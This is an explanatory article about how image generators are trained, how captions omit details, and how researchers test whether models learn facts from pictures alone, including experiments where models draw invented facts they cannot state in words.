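# Inferring what an image generator knows from the pictures it makes

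## How image generators are trained and what captions leave out

An image generator is a computer model that produces pictures, usually from a written request called a prompt. Engineers train it on a very large collection of images, each paired with text called a caption. Generated pictures now contain much correct detail that nobody asked for, and researchers have begun to treat that detail as evidence about what the models have learned.

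If someone types "a white bathtub next to a window", a good generator produces a bathroom where daylight comes through the glass, the tub casts its shadow on the side away from the window, and the taps are within a bather's reach. The prompt doesn't mention these details, and captions of bathtub photographs seldom do. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh et al., 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3, shows a bathtub photograph next to the text that came with it on the web. That text advertises an online plumbing shop and doesn't include the word "bathtub".

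The shadow is an unstated detail, which is a feature of a generated picture that the prompt doesn't name or describe. A model that repeatedly gets such details right may have learned something about light, or it may have copied a bathroom from its training set. Deciding between these explanations has to start with how training works and what text came with the training images.

### One training step

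Most leading generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems build on, and Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, extended it to captions. One step goes like this:

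1. Take an image $x_0$ and its caption $y$ from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level $t$ at random, from 1 (almost clean) to 1,000 (almost nothing but noise).
3. Draw a pattern of random noise $\epsilon$ and mix it into the image: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises.
4. Feed the network the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. It outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$.
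5. Compute the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\|^2$ and adjust the network's weights slightly to make it smaller.

The network receives the caption only as an input, and the training error doesn't measure whether the network could have written it. The error does measure the whole image. Subtracting the right noise from $x_t$ and rescaling gives $x_0$, so a guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean picture. A region the caption doesn't mention therefore counts as much as one it describes at length.

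Suppose heavy noise hides everything in the bathtub photograph except a bright patch on the left and a pale smear in the middle, and the caption is still the plumbing shop's advertisement. A network that predicts a darker floor to the right of the smear will, on average, make a smaller error than one that predicts a darker floor to the left, so the weight update favors the first prediction. The same thing happens with every photograph of an object beside a window.

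Training does not push a network to learn every detail of a picture. According to the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the best possible guess at the added noise is the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced the noisy image. Training therefore rewards a network for learning whatever can be predicted from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. Shadows are fairly predictable, but the grain of a particular floorboard is not, and a network can reduce the resulting error only by memorising the photograph. This is a reason to expect that a generator picks up regularities no caption states, but it does not establish how many it picks up or in what form.

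The training method has changed somewhat since 2020. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading systems now use a variant called flow matching. The network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. Training still uses a squared error that scores the image.

Autoregressive image models work more like language models. They turn an image into a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, and predict each token from the ones before it. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) also describes a hybrid, masked diffusion, in which a random share of the tokens is hidden during training and the model must restore them.

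A unified multimodal model can take in and produce both text and images. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, list some models that predict both text and images as tokens in order, and others that predict text token by token but generate images by diffusion. Both kinds learn to produce text, unlike a plain diffusion generator. But when the task is to generate an image, the caption is again the input and the image is the target.

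### The parts of a deployed system

The network that removes the noise is only one part of an image generator. In many systems, a language model called a prompt rewriter first expands the user's request into a detailed paragraph. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes this as standard practice and uses GPT-5.5 for it by default. A text encoder then turns the paragraph into numbers that guide the network. The network starts from noise and removes it in steps, usually working on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

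Some systems also search the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can bring live search results into a picture, and Google's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* describes a similar link to Google Search. A correct detail in a picture may therefore have come from any of several sources, including a web page the system had just fetched.

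The text encoder is often a model that has already been trained separately. In the Lens system it is GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters. The team kept it frozen while training the generator, so everything GPT-OSS had learned from text, it learned before training on captioned images began.

### Why captions leave things out

People do not write down what they expect readers to know. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* named the resulting gap between the world and its description "reporting bias". They worked on programs that extract general knowledge from text by counting, assuming that whatever appears often is probably true. But the counts did not match how common things are in the world. In one program's output, eyes turned up as something people can have nearly a million times, and spleens fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion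 words of web text, "murdered" occurred some 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times.

Gordon and Van Durme's explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People usually don't mention that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs, but they do mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg. The two also suggest that some knowledge never gets stated in text because people acquire it before they can speak, by handling things. They learn, for example, that solid objects keep their shape and that a person cannot grab what is out of reach. Much of what makes a picture look right depends on this kind of knowledge.

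Captions show the same pattern, and their readers can usually see the image too. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) gives a rough measure from 500 Flickr photographs in which annotators had labelled nearly everything. The average photograph contained about eight main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them. People also leave out properties. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) cites psycholinguistic research in which people notice typical properties but do not mention them.

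Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent measurement in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They searched caption collections for words that signal spatial relations, counts, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see how often the words described the image. They estimate that about 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of images and text from the web, express a spatial relation and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

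People can include negations and references to before or after in captions, but they rarely do unless asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs captioned by paid annotators, two captions in a hundred contained a negation and two contained a reference to before or after. With instructions that asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

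Omissions in captions seriously harm the image-reading models that Kamath and colleagues study. The CLIP models they tested learn by matching images to captions, and scored between 26% and 31% on spatial relations, where guessing gives 25%. Larger models did no better. These models learn from an image only what helps match it to its text. If no caption contains "left of", a diffusion generator gets no practice in connecting those words with a layout, and it may well draw the wrong thing when a prompt uses them. But the layouts are still in its training images, and getting them wrong still increases the training error.

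An image holds far more information than its caption, as a rough calculation illustrates. The 12-word caption "a white bathtub stands on a wooden floor beside a large window" holds 120 bits at about ten bits per word, a generous figure for compressed English. A compressed photograph of 100 kilobytes holds 800,000 bits, more than six thousand times as many. This comparison overstates the useful information in the image. Ho and colleagues found that most of the bits their model needed to encode an image went on details too fine to notice, which is one reason Rombach and colleagues compress images before training on them. But even if 99% of the photograph's bits were discarded, the remaining 8,000 would still outnumber the caption's by more than sixty to one. Many of those would describe incidental details of one bathroom on one afternoon, which don't count as knowledge, but a generator could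 learn from the patterns that recur across images.

### Machine-written captions

Developers noticed the problem years ago because generators were ignoring parts of their prompts. Betker and colleagues blamed the captions, which they said leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, ordinary colours and sizes, and any text visible in the image. They trained a captioning model to write long descriptions and used those for 95% of the captions in DALL-E 3's training. For the bathtub photograph, the model wrote a paragraph that mentioned three pendant lights, a potted plant and a large window that lets in natural light, but not which way the shadows fall.

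Most text-to-image models since then have used machine-written captions, according to Zeng and colleagues, who trained their own model only on such captions. The *Lens* team had GPT-4.1 caption 800 million images, at an average of 109 words each. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes captions in Chinese and English, some of them structured records with separate entries for subject, background, style, composition and visible text.

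Long captions also explain why prompt rewriters have spread. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on long captions and then gave it the short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear. It scored 0.17, but 0.73 when a language model expanded the same prompts into paragraphs. A model trained only on short captions scored 0.47 on the short prompts and 0.60 on the expanded ones. It therefore works best to train on long captions and have another model lengthen the user's prompt. This makes unstated details harder to study, because a detail missing from the user's prompt may be present in the text that reaches the generator.

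The gap between image and caption has therefore narrowed but not closed. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a 109-word caption holds about 1,100 bits, against 8,000 for the drastically reduced photograph. The captions are also not always right. Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026) report in *VIVECaption* that captioning models invent things and miss fine detail. The original web captions, the older alternative, are worse. In the open training set that *MONET* (2026) introduces, they sometimes miss the content of the image entirely.

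Captioning models also leave things out, because they learned to write from people, who do the same. Kamath and colleagues found this in the training text of LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images. GPT-4 had written much of that text, under instructions to include counts and relative positions. Words for both became more common, but many were wrong, such as "left of" where "right of" was correct. In a separate test, people who had to write longer captions mostly added more of the kinds of details they would have mentioned anyway.

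Captions are no longer the only text that shapes a generator. After the main training, *Lens* adds a stage of reinforcement learning that scores generated pictures against written checklists. One sample prompt asks for "crisp midday shadows" on a playground, and its checklist includes an item on whether the whole scene is physically plausible. This stage explicitly corrects the generator on some of the things that people never used to write down.

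### Three senses of "beyond the captions"

The claim that a generator has learned more than its captions contain can mean any of three things, each of which requires very different evidence.

The weakest claim about what captions leave out concerns a single image. The bathtub photograph, for example, shows a shadow that its caption does not mention. Anyone with access to the training set can check this, and almost every image contains some detail that its caption omits. This does not establish much, because the 800 million captions may include thousands that describe shadows falling away from windows, and the generator could have learned the connection from those.

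A stronger claim is that no caption in the training set states the detail. Testing it requires the whole set, which developers of leading models mostly keep private even when they release the model itself, as Zeng and colleagues complain. Researchers can search open collections, but a keyword search misses captions that state the detail in other words. A search for "shadow", for example, would miss "lit from the left" and "the far side of the tub is dark".

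The strongest claim is that the detail appears in no text that any part of the system was trained on. This includes everything the text encoder was trained on before it was attached to a generator, which for a language model like GPT-OSS is a vast body of writing with no images. A physics textbook counts, and in practice so does a sentence that takes a fact for granted, because a model can learn the fact without seeing it stated. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" reveals how many legs a person normally has, though nobody would bother to say so.

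Only the strongest claim, which also rules out such hints, would show that a detail must have come from the images. That claim is nearly impossible to establish for an ordinary fact about shadows or bathtubs, so Li and colleagues invented facts, such as the number on a fictional jersey, and put them only in the training images.

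## Facts learned from the images alone

Image generators can learn facts that appear in their training pictures but not in the text. When researchers test this with invented facts, the models draw many of them correctly but mostly fail to state them in words. The models learn these facts because of how training scores a picture.

### What the pixel error rewards

Suppose the window is on the left in half of the bathtub photographs and on the right in the other half. The patch of floor to the right of the tub has a brightness of 0.3 when the window is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. A network that doesn't use the window's position does best by predicting 0.5 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.04 per pixel. A network that detects the window's side from the noisy image can predict 0.3 or 0.7 and avoid that error. Over a patch of 5,000 pixels, this reduces the total squared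 error by 200 on every photograph, even if no caption mentions a shadow.

To put this generally, let $m$ be the average of all the clean images that could lie behind a given noisy image and caption, weighted by how probable each one is. Let $f$ be the network's guess at the clean image. The expected error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_0 - f\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x_0 - m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m - f\|^2$$

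The first part is the error that even a perfect network would make. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this error equals the variance that remains in the clean image once the noisy one is known, so it depends on the dataset and the noise but not on the network. It is near zero when there is little noise and approaches the variance of the whole dataset when noise hides everything. Training can reduce only the second part. Any regularity that shifts $m$, such as the link between window and shadow, adds to this second part until the network learns it. The same reasoning applies to generators that work on compressed images or on tokens.

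The caption gives the model one more clue to the clean image. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this clue helps by training 15 copies of one model on the same images with differently written captions. They measured a caption's information by how much the image raises the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the caption. The final training error fell almost linearly as this measure rose (correlation −0.984). Longer descriptions of the same objects and relationships made almost no difference.

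Pixel error rewards learning about shadows, but minimising it completely would reward copying, because with a finite training set, the guesses with the lowest possible error lead back to the training pictures. Networks can still learn about shadows before they start copying. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, find that diffusion networks learn general structure first and memorise individual images much later, after a delay that grows with the size of the training set.

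In one small experiment, a network learned a rule without captions. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained a diffusion model on 4,000 tiny drawings of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow, with the sun and shadow always on opposite sides of the pole. Of 2,000 pictures the trained model made, about 30% were unusable, typically because an element was missing. Of the remaining 1,400 or so, only one had the sun and shadow on the same side.

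In the drawings, the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow also lay on a straight line, so the sun's position fixed the shadow's length. The model learned this stricter rule only loosely. Its pictures followed the trend, but only ten came within 1% of the right proportions. This is roughly what one would expect from the pixel error, because a slightly overlong shadow gets only a pixel or two wrong, while a shadow on the wrong side has all its pixels in the wrong place.

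Han and colleagues also prove that a simple diffusion network cannot learn an exact rule of this kind. But the network in their proof processes each patch of the image separately, so it cannot pass information from the sun to the shadow. The proof therefore has little bearing on generators that pass information across the whole image.

Size and contrast affect both how well and how soon a network learns something. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) calculated how training proceeds in simplified diffusion networks. A pattern with a tenth of the variance took about ten times as long to learn, so the networks learned broad layout early. They suggest that details such as letter strokes and finger joints come late. Their experiments confirmed this order in fully connected networks, but convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image,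 learned many patterns at nearly the same time.

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) objected to learning from pixels because what varies most from picture to picture need not be what matters. They split images into components and trained classifiers to recognise the objects from only some of them. The highest-variance components, which together carried 90% of the pixel variance, gave 45% accuracy. The lowest-variance components, which together carried only 20%, gave 55%. A digit on a jersey can likewise matter while covering little of the picture, so getting it wrong adds only a little to a network's pixel error. Training to reduce that error therefore favours learning the digit to some extent, but experiments are needed to show whether a network does learn it.

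### Invented facts that only the pictures show

Li and colleagues call their method Knowledge Transfer Probing. A language model invented 350 facts about a fictional "MagicWorld", 50 in each of seven categories. Each fact has an entity, an attribute and a value. In one, the entity is Arvenbrock's jersey, the attribute is its number and the value is 10. An image generator drew a base picture for each fact and then about 25 edited versions in different settings. A vision-language model removed faulty pictures and wrote captions for the remaining 8,552. A language model checked that neither the captions nor the invented names revealed the value, so it appeared only in the pictures.

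The team fine-tuned three unified multimodal models on these pairs. BAGEL has separate branches for reading and making images, SenseNova-U1 works directly on pixels, and GLM-Omni, the team's own model, handles images as tokens. The team also trained the models on 10,000 unrelated written questions so that an unfamiliar answer format would not lower their scores.

Each model then took two tests. *Visual accessibility* is the share of facts it gets right when it draws the entity, according to a judge model. *Textual accessibility* is the share it gets right when it answers a written question without an image. The table gives both as percentages, with visual accessibility first.

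| What the pictures show | Guessing | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 17 | 20 / 14 | 70 / 16 | 32 / 20 |
| Number of items in a collection | 25 | 42 / 14 | 46 / 24 | 34 / 32 |
| Number on a jersey | 0 | 4 / 0 | 72 / 2 | 88 / 0 |
| Shape of a badge | 20 | 58 / 10 | 88 / 20 | 98 / 20 |
| Larger country on a map | 50 | 60 / 24 | 24 / 40 | 98 / 68 |
| Stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
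| Title of a book | 0 | 36 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| **Average** | **16** | **31 / 9** | **54 / 15** | **61 / 20** |

The jerseys are the clearest case. SenseNova-U1 drew the right number on 88% of them but stated the right number for none. A jersey number is very easy to put into words, so difficulty describing it can't explain the failure.

The evidence for direct transfer from images to language is weak, although Li and colleagues describe the written answers as direct but partial transfer. Two of the three models scored below guessing on average. SenseNova-U1 beat guessing by four points, and most of that came from the maps, where it named the larger country 34 times out of 50 when guessing would give 25. Some of the drawing scores are also weak. BAGEL got the font colour right one time in five, when picking at random would give one in six.

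The next experiment asked whether the facts were in the models but hard to reach. The team divided the entities in each category into two halves and wrote ten questions with answers about each entity in the first half. They then tested the models on the second half, whose values had still appeared only in pictures. After this training SenseNova-U1 named the right shape for 68% of the test badges, up from 20%. BAGEL's average rose from 9% to 15% and SenseNova-U1's from 20% to 28%, while GLM-Omni's slipped from 15% to 13%. (The earlier averages cover all 50 facts in a category and the later ones only the 25 test facts, so small differences mean little.)

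A further version added training examples that mixed words and pictures, in which the model writes some reasoning, draws the entity, describes what the drawing shows and then answers. SenseNova-U1's score on test badges rose again, to 84%. GLM-Omni, which had gained nothing from written questions alone, went from 12% to 64% on badges and from 0% to 40% on flags. The drawing itself appears to matter, because when the team kept the mixed examples but stopped training GLM-Omni on the image portions, its average fell from 27% to 14%.

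None of this helped with jersey numbers or book titles, where accuracy on test entities stayed at 0% in all three models. The models did learn from direct teaching, answering 72% of jersey questions about entities in the first half, but they did not generalize to the rest.

Letting the model draw before it answered did help with jerseys. Given a written question, each model that had trained on the mixed examples first generated a picture and then read the answer off it. Scores on the test jerseys rose from 0% to 4% for BAGEL, 20% for SenseNova-U1 and 36% for GLM-Omni. Averages across all categories rose from 17% to 21% for BAGEL, from 29% to 35% for SenseNova-U1 and from 27% to 41% for GLM-Omni. SenseNova-U1 answered 69 when asked in words about the jersey of one Dulmark. When it drew the jersey first, it put the correct number, 31, on the back and gave that as its answer.

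### Recall as a rival explanation

The drawing test has a weakness because Li and colleagues took each drawing prompt from the training captions for the same fact. A model had therefore already seen the prompt paragraph paired with a picture, and it could have reproduced that picture, including the number, without linking the number to the name.

The captions also contained many cues. One for Dulmark's jersey is well over a hundred words long and mentions a teal shirt of perforated mesh, a blue velvet armchair and a pair of teal shoes on an oak floor. The written question gave only a name and an attribute. This difference in cues may explain some of the gap between drawing and answering.

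The short training makes exact recall somewhat less likely. The models trained for 1,500 to 4,000 steps on batches of 8 or 16. If each item in a batch was one example, no model trained on each picture more than about four times. But all the pictures of a given jersey were edits of one base image, so the same shirt with the same number appeared many times.

The badge results are much harder to explain by stored pictures that only a long caption can retrieve. SenseNova-U1 named the right shape for 21 of 25 test badges in reply to a short question, which would not retrieve such a picture, so the name alone must have led to the shape. The remaining alternative explanation is that a caption hinted at the shape and the checking model missed it.

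When a model draws before answering, it also starts from a short question. GLM-Omni got 9 of the 25 test jersey numbers right this way (36%) and SenseNova-U1 got 5 (20%), while a random guess between 0 and 99 would hardly ever be right. The same models reached 72% and 88% with training captions as prompts. Part of the drop may come from losing the captions' cues, but the models had also been trained differently by then and had to read their own drawings correctly.

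Another flaw lowers the drawing scores. For maps, jerseys and books, the judge model also required correct lettering, allowing one to three wrong characters in names and titles. A map counted only if both country names were legible. GLM-Omni scored 24% on maps, about half of what random guessing would score on the sizes alone, so poor spelling probably lowered its score more than ignorance did. The exact size of the gap between drawing and stating is therefore uncertain, and in some categories the drawing score is a poor measure of what the model has learned.

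Li and colleagues also report that a model was more likely to state a fact correctly in words if it had drawn that fact correctly. After the mixed training, SenseNova-U1 answered correctly for 44% of the facts it had drawn correctly and for 8% of the others. However, these figures pool all seven categories. SenseNova-U1 is good at badges and maps in both tests and fails at flags in both, which would produce such a gap even if there were no link between the two abilities within any category.

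### Posters, faces and made-up words

The same gap appears when the prompt is little more than a name. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) named their paper *Modal Aphasia* after the medical term for an inability to produce or understand language. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. Claude Opus 4.1 compared both attempts with the original, drew up a checklist for each poster and graded the attempts against it. The team then verified the results by hand.

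The drawings failed about 6% of the checklist items, and the descriptions failed 45%. For the poster of the second Harry Potter film, the drawing met 16 of 17 items. The description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which is on the poster.

The checklists are biased against the descriptions. Some items rule out a specific invented detail, such as the presence of Snape, and were added only because one of the attempts had included it. Only the descriptions made such mistakes, so they were bound to do badly on these items. The paper gives counts by poster for one grading run, in which 21 of the 143 items were of this type. Removing them narrows the gap a little, but the descriptions still failed 43 of the remaining 122 items (35%), while the drawings failed 6 (5%).

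The famous posters were chosen to test recall. The team picked ones that ChatGPT could reproduce and left out Gemini and Grok models that could not, so the result applies only to ChatGPT. Outsiders also cannot see how ChatGPT makes a picture. If it uses a separate image model, the posters might be stored there, and the part that writes text would have no access to them.

To rule that out, Aerni and colleagues used two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They created 600 portraits of invented people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five choices of accessory, and gave each person a random name. Each prompt contained only the name. They fine-tuned only the language model at the core of each system, which also produces the written answers.

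Both models learned to draw the right features for a name. When they had to pick the same features from a multiple-choice list, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely above the 20% or so that guessing would give. Multiple choice should have made the written test easier, since the right answer was among the options. Only the language model in each system had changed, so whatever the systems had learned about the faces was stored in the same component that failed to describe them.

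Recall could still explain the results for faces, more so than for jerseys. There was one portrait per name, and Janus-Pro's training amounted to about a hundred passes over the set, so it may have memorized the 600 pictures without learning anything more general.

Aerni and colleagues invented 22 words for six colours, five patterns, four positions and seven shapes. For example, "leamasifer" means triangle. Each image combined one colour, pattern, position and shape, which gives 840 possible images, and its prompt was the four matching words. The team trained the models on 672 of the combinations and held back the other 168.

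Both models drew the unseen combinations with high accuracy. They can't have copied these from training pictures, so they must have learned what each word contributes to an image. The test is fairly easy, because the training set contains 80% of all combinations, so nearly every new image differs from several training images in a single feature. But to change that feature correctly, a model must still have learned which word stands for which feature.

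The models again did badly when asked in writing what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but did worse than chance when asked which position a word stood for. Its best written score was 23% on shape words, compared with 14% for guessing. There are only seven shape words, so that difference amounts to less than one word.

Aerni and colleagues also tried telling ChatGPT to visualise a poster before describing it. The descriptions were still far worse than the drawings. ChatGPT did not generate a picture when told to visualise one, whereas the models that improved in the jersey test had generated a picture and could read the number from it.

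### Why the words don't follow

In the badge and made-up-word experiments, only the training images showed what each name referred to. The models still used that link in ways that copying a training picture cannot explain. In one experiment they answered a short written question, and in the other they drew a new combination. So a model can learn facts from images alone. The jersey and face examples show that a model can still fail to give such facts when asked in writing, so a wrong written answer is poor evidence that it never learned them.

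Aerni and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of task models are trained on. On the web, a film's title often appears with its poster but seldom with a careful description of the poster. Training on captioned images likewise teaches a model to go from a name to a picture, never from the name to a sentence about the picture. The badge results fit this explanation, because training a model to answer questions about some badges also enabled it to answer questions about the others. The jersey results fit it less well. Perhaps learning to match pictures to five shape words is easier than learning to match them to a hundred numbers, but neither study tests this.

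Both teams fine-tuned models that had already finished their main training, so the gap might come from adding facts late. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar gap when researchers at Meta and Oxford varied the main training data. They used computer-rendered scenes of simple objects and removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from all the captioning and question-answering examples. The model still learned to draw yellow objects on request, but it did about as badly on questions about them as a model trained without yellow in any task. Each question came with a picture that showed the answer.

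However, the training in drawing did help the model learn faster later. When the researchers trained both models on examples that included the missing concept, the accuracy of the model that had already learned to draw it averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher than the other model's on questions about colours and shapes over the next 2,000 steps.

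## What it means to say that an image generator knows something

SenseNova-U1 could draw most of the invented jersey numbers but could not state them. Whether it knew the numbers depends on the meaning of "know", which has several senses when applied to image generators. The benchmark *KnowVis* (2026) defines grounding in world knowledge as the ability to "identify, retrieve, reason over, and visually express" the knowledge that a prompt calls for. This usefully separates knowledge from following a prompt's explicit instructions and from making an attractive picture. But a viewer can check only what the finished picture expresses, and can't tell from the picture alone whether the generator worked out where a shadow should go, applied a rule of thumb or copied a shadow.

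### Four claims of rising strength

Take the bathtub again, with a window on its left and a shadow on its right. Someone who says that the generator knows how the shadow falls could be making any of these claims:

- *Association.* When the window is on the left, the generator puts the shadow on the right more often than it otherwise would.
- *Regularity.* It also does this in scenes unlike any in its training set, such as a grand piano in a greenhouse.
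- *Internal variable.* Its activations, the numbers it computes while it works, include a quantity that tracks the direction of the light, and the network uses that quantity to place the shadow.
- *Transfer.* What it learned by drawing shadows helps it with other tasks, such as spotting a faked shadow in a photograph or answering a written question about the light.

Counting shadows in ordinary bathroom pictures can establish that an image generator has learned an association. Establishing that it has learned a regularity requires testing it on unfamiliar scenes. Establishing that it has an internal variable requires measurements inside the network, and establishing transfer requires testing it on a second task.

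The claims get stronger down the list, but a model can satisfy a later one only in part, or an earlier one in an unexpected way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could correctly predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, without having a model of the game in any useful sense. An internal variable can also be what they call local, working only in some situations. For example, a light-direction variable might affect shadows in indoor scenes but not in landscapes.

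Evidence of transfer has to show that learning through one task changed what the model could do in another. Good results on both tasks are not enough, because a unified multimodal model might have learned to draw shadows from photographs and to answer questions about them from physics textbooks, with no connection between the two. The badge experiment showed transfer, because SenseNova-U1 could name shapes that it had seen only in pictures.

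### Ranking right pictures above wrong ones

Research on language models offers a precise definition of knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) object to judging a model by one answer, because that answer may change with the wording of the question or the method for picking words from the model's probabilities. A model can even produce a wrong answer while giving a correct one a higher probability. They therefore base their definition on how the model scores every plausible answer.

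For the question $q$, "What is the capital of France?", the correct answers include "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and the plausible wrong ones include "London". Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S_M(q,a)$ be a score that some method derives from the model $M$. The model's knowledge, for this question, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

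$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S_M(q,a) > S_M(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Two correct phrasings and three wrong cities make six pairs. If "the city of Paris" scores below "London" but the correct answer scores higher in every other pair, $K_q$ is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. The model's degree of knowledge of the fact is the average of $K_q$ over all the ways to phrase the question, and an average of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

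The result depends on how answers are scored. One method uses the probability the model gives an answer, and another uses a small classifier that reads the model's activations. When the classifier ranks answers better than any score based on the output probabilities, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge. They found it in all three language models they tested. They require that the classifier not be trained on the fact being tested, because it could then supply the answer itself.

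The same idea works for pictures. Replace the question with a prompt $y$ and the answers with pictures $x$, and let the score be the denoising error with its sign reversed, averaged over noise levels and noise patterns:

$$S(y,x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\|^2$$

A picture gets a high score if the network is good at finding noise added to it. The test is whether a picture of a bathtub with its shadow on the correct side scores higher than the same picture with the shadow on the wrong side.

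One part of the definition has to change. Gekhman and colleagues compare every correct answer with every wrong one, but pictures differ in too many irrelevant ways for that. A plain wall is easier to denoise than patterned tiles, so a plain bathroom with a wrong shadow could outscore a tiled one with a right shadow. It is better to compare each correct picture $x_i$ only with its own minimally altered version $\tilde x_i$:

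$$K_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[S(y,x_i) > S(y,\tilde x_i)\right]$$

The altered picture may also score lower for an unrelated reason, such as a smudge left by an editor who moved the shadow by hand. It is safer to render four versions of the scene with the same software, one for each combination of window on the left or right and shadow on the left or right. A generator that scores shadows on the right higher regardless of where the window is will then get exactly half of the comparisons correct.

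Linguists have long used such minimal pairs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". A similar test for an image generator would be a scene with a large white poster beside the bathtub, on the side away from the window. A generator that places shadows opposite the brightest patch might get the shadows wrong.

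A high score on familiar bathrooms supports only the claim that the generator has learned an association, while a high score on unfamiliar scenes supports the claim that it has learned a regularity. Neither result can establish that the generator has an internal variable, because many different computations could produce the same ranking.

### Competence and performance

A ranking test doesn't require the generator to draw anything, which removes one possible reason for failure. This matters because a system can fail at a task for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar and performance as the constrained way that knowledge shows up in actual speech. A native speaker who says "I swimmed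 yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has just made a slip.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines, and illustrates it with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. They expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this. The image-ranking test resembles the staring test because it measures which of two scenes fits the system's expectations without requiring the system to produce a scene.

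A low score is not good evidence that an image generator lacks knowledge when another weakness could explain it. GLM-Omni lost credit for its maps because its lettering was poor, and the model that Zeng and colleagues trained only on long captions did badly on short prompts until a language model expanded them.

The distinction can be used to excuse any failure. Firestone's other example shows how to prevent this. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it much safer to conclude that the competence was missing. Likewise, anyone who blames a wrong shadow on poor rendering should test the generator in a way that doesn't require it to render. If it also scores the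 wrong shadow above the right one, poor rendering becomes a much weaker explanation.

### When success is a coincidence

A system can also perform well without being competent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as behaviour that scores well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that even consistent success may not be enough. They imagine Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these vases before and memorised which were which. Or he may be picking out the battered vases, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries.

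They propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing. They don't assume that models have intentions. The explanation must predict how the output responds to changes in the input, which should alter the output only when they are relevant to the task. A language model instructed to answer 57 to everything will give the right answer to 23 + 34, but it isn't adding, because it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

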